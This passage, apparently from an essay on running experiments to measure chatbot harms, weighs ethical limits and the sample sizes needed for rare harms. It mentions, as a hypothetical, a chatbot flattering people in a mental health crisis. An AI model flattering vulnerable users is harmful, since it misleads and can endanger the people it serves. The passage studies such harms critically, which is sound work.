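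These experiments also have ethical limits. Removing a suspect behaviour for half of users is easier to justify than adding it, because the experiment leaves nobody worse off. Even so, once there is good evidence of harm, the company should end the experiment and give everyone the better version, as the researchers did in the heart-drug trial. It would be wrong to make a chatbot flatter people in a mental health crisis to measure the damage. Liang and colleagues simulated consequences partly because exposing people to real ones is ethically difficult. Following users for months may also require private information about their work or health, which they should be free to withhold.

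Rare harms are the hardest to study this way. Suppose a behaviour raises the risk of a serious harm from 1 in 10,000 users to 2 in 10,000. To detect this increase reliably, an experiment would need about 235,000 people in each group, and the behaviour would cause serious harm to about 24 people.
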